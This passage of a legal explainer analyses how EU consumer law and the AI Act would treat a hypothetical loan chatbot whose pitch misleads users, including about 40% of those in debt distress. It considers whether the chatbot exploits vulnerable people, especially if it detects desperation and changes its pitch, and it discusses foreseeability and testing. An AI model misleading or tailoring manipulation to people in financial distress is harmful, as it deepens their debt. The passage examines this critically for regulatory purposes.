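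Even if the company aimed the pitch at everybody, EU consumer law also considers whom a practice reaches, and people looking for this kind of loan are more likely than others to be in debt distress. If half of the chatbot's users are in debt distress, it misleads about 22% of its users, not 5%. The separate rule for vulnerable groups fits less well, because debt isn't among the characteristics it lists. However, the preamble introduces those characteristics with "such as", so a court might be able to include debt. EU countries may also set stricter rules for financial services.

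#### Does the chatbot exploit the debt?

Under the AI Act, serious debt could count as a specific economic situation. The Commission gives extreme poverty as an example and says the category is meant mainly for relatively stable circumstances, so a long-standing debt problem should fit more easily than one late bill. The harm could also be significant, since people already behind on their repayments would owe more.

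It is harder to say whether the chatbot exploits the situation of people in debt. If it gives everyone the same pitch, they may simply be more likely to misunderstand it. The Commission similarly regards AI applications that people with disabilities can't use as inaccessible but not exploitative. If the chatbot works out from the conversation that someone is desperate and then changes its pitch, the case for exploitation is much stronger. Both versions of the chatbot could produce the 40% fooling rate, so that figure can't distinguish them. Researchers could instead test the chatbot on pairs of simulated customers who differ only in their debts.

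#### What the company should have known

Under both EU consumer law and the Commission's guidelines, it matters what a company could reasonably have foreseen. A company that had measured the 40% rate could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. This might tempt companies not to test vulnerable groups, but not knowing about a harm is a weak defence when they could reasonably have foreseen it.

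An ordinary test could easily miss the problem. In a random sample of 1,000 adults, the pitch would mislead about 50 people, including 20 of the 50 participants in debt distress. The company would see the pattern only if it had asked participants about their debts.
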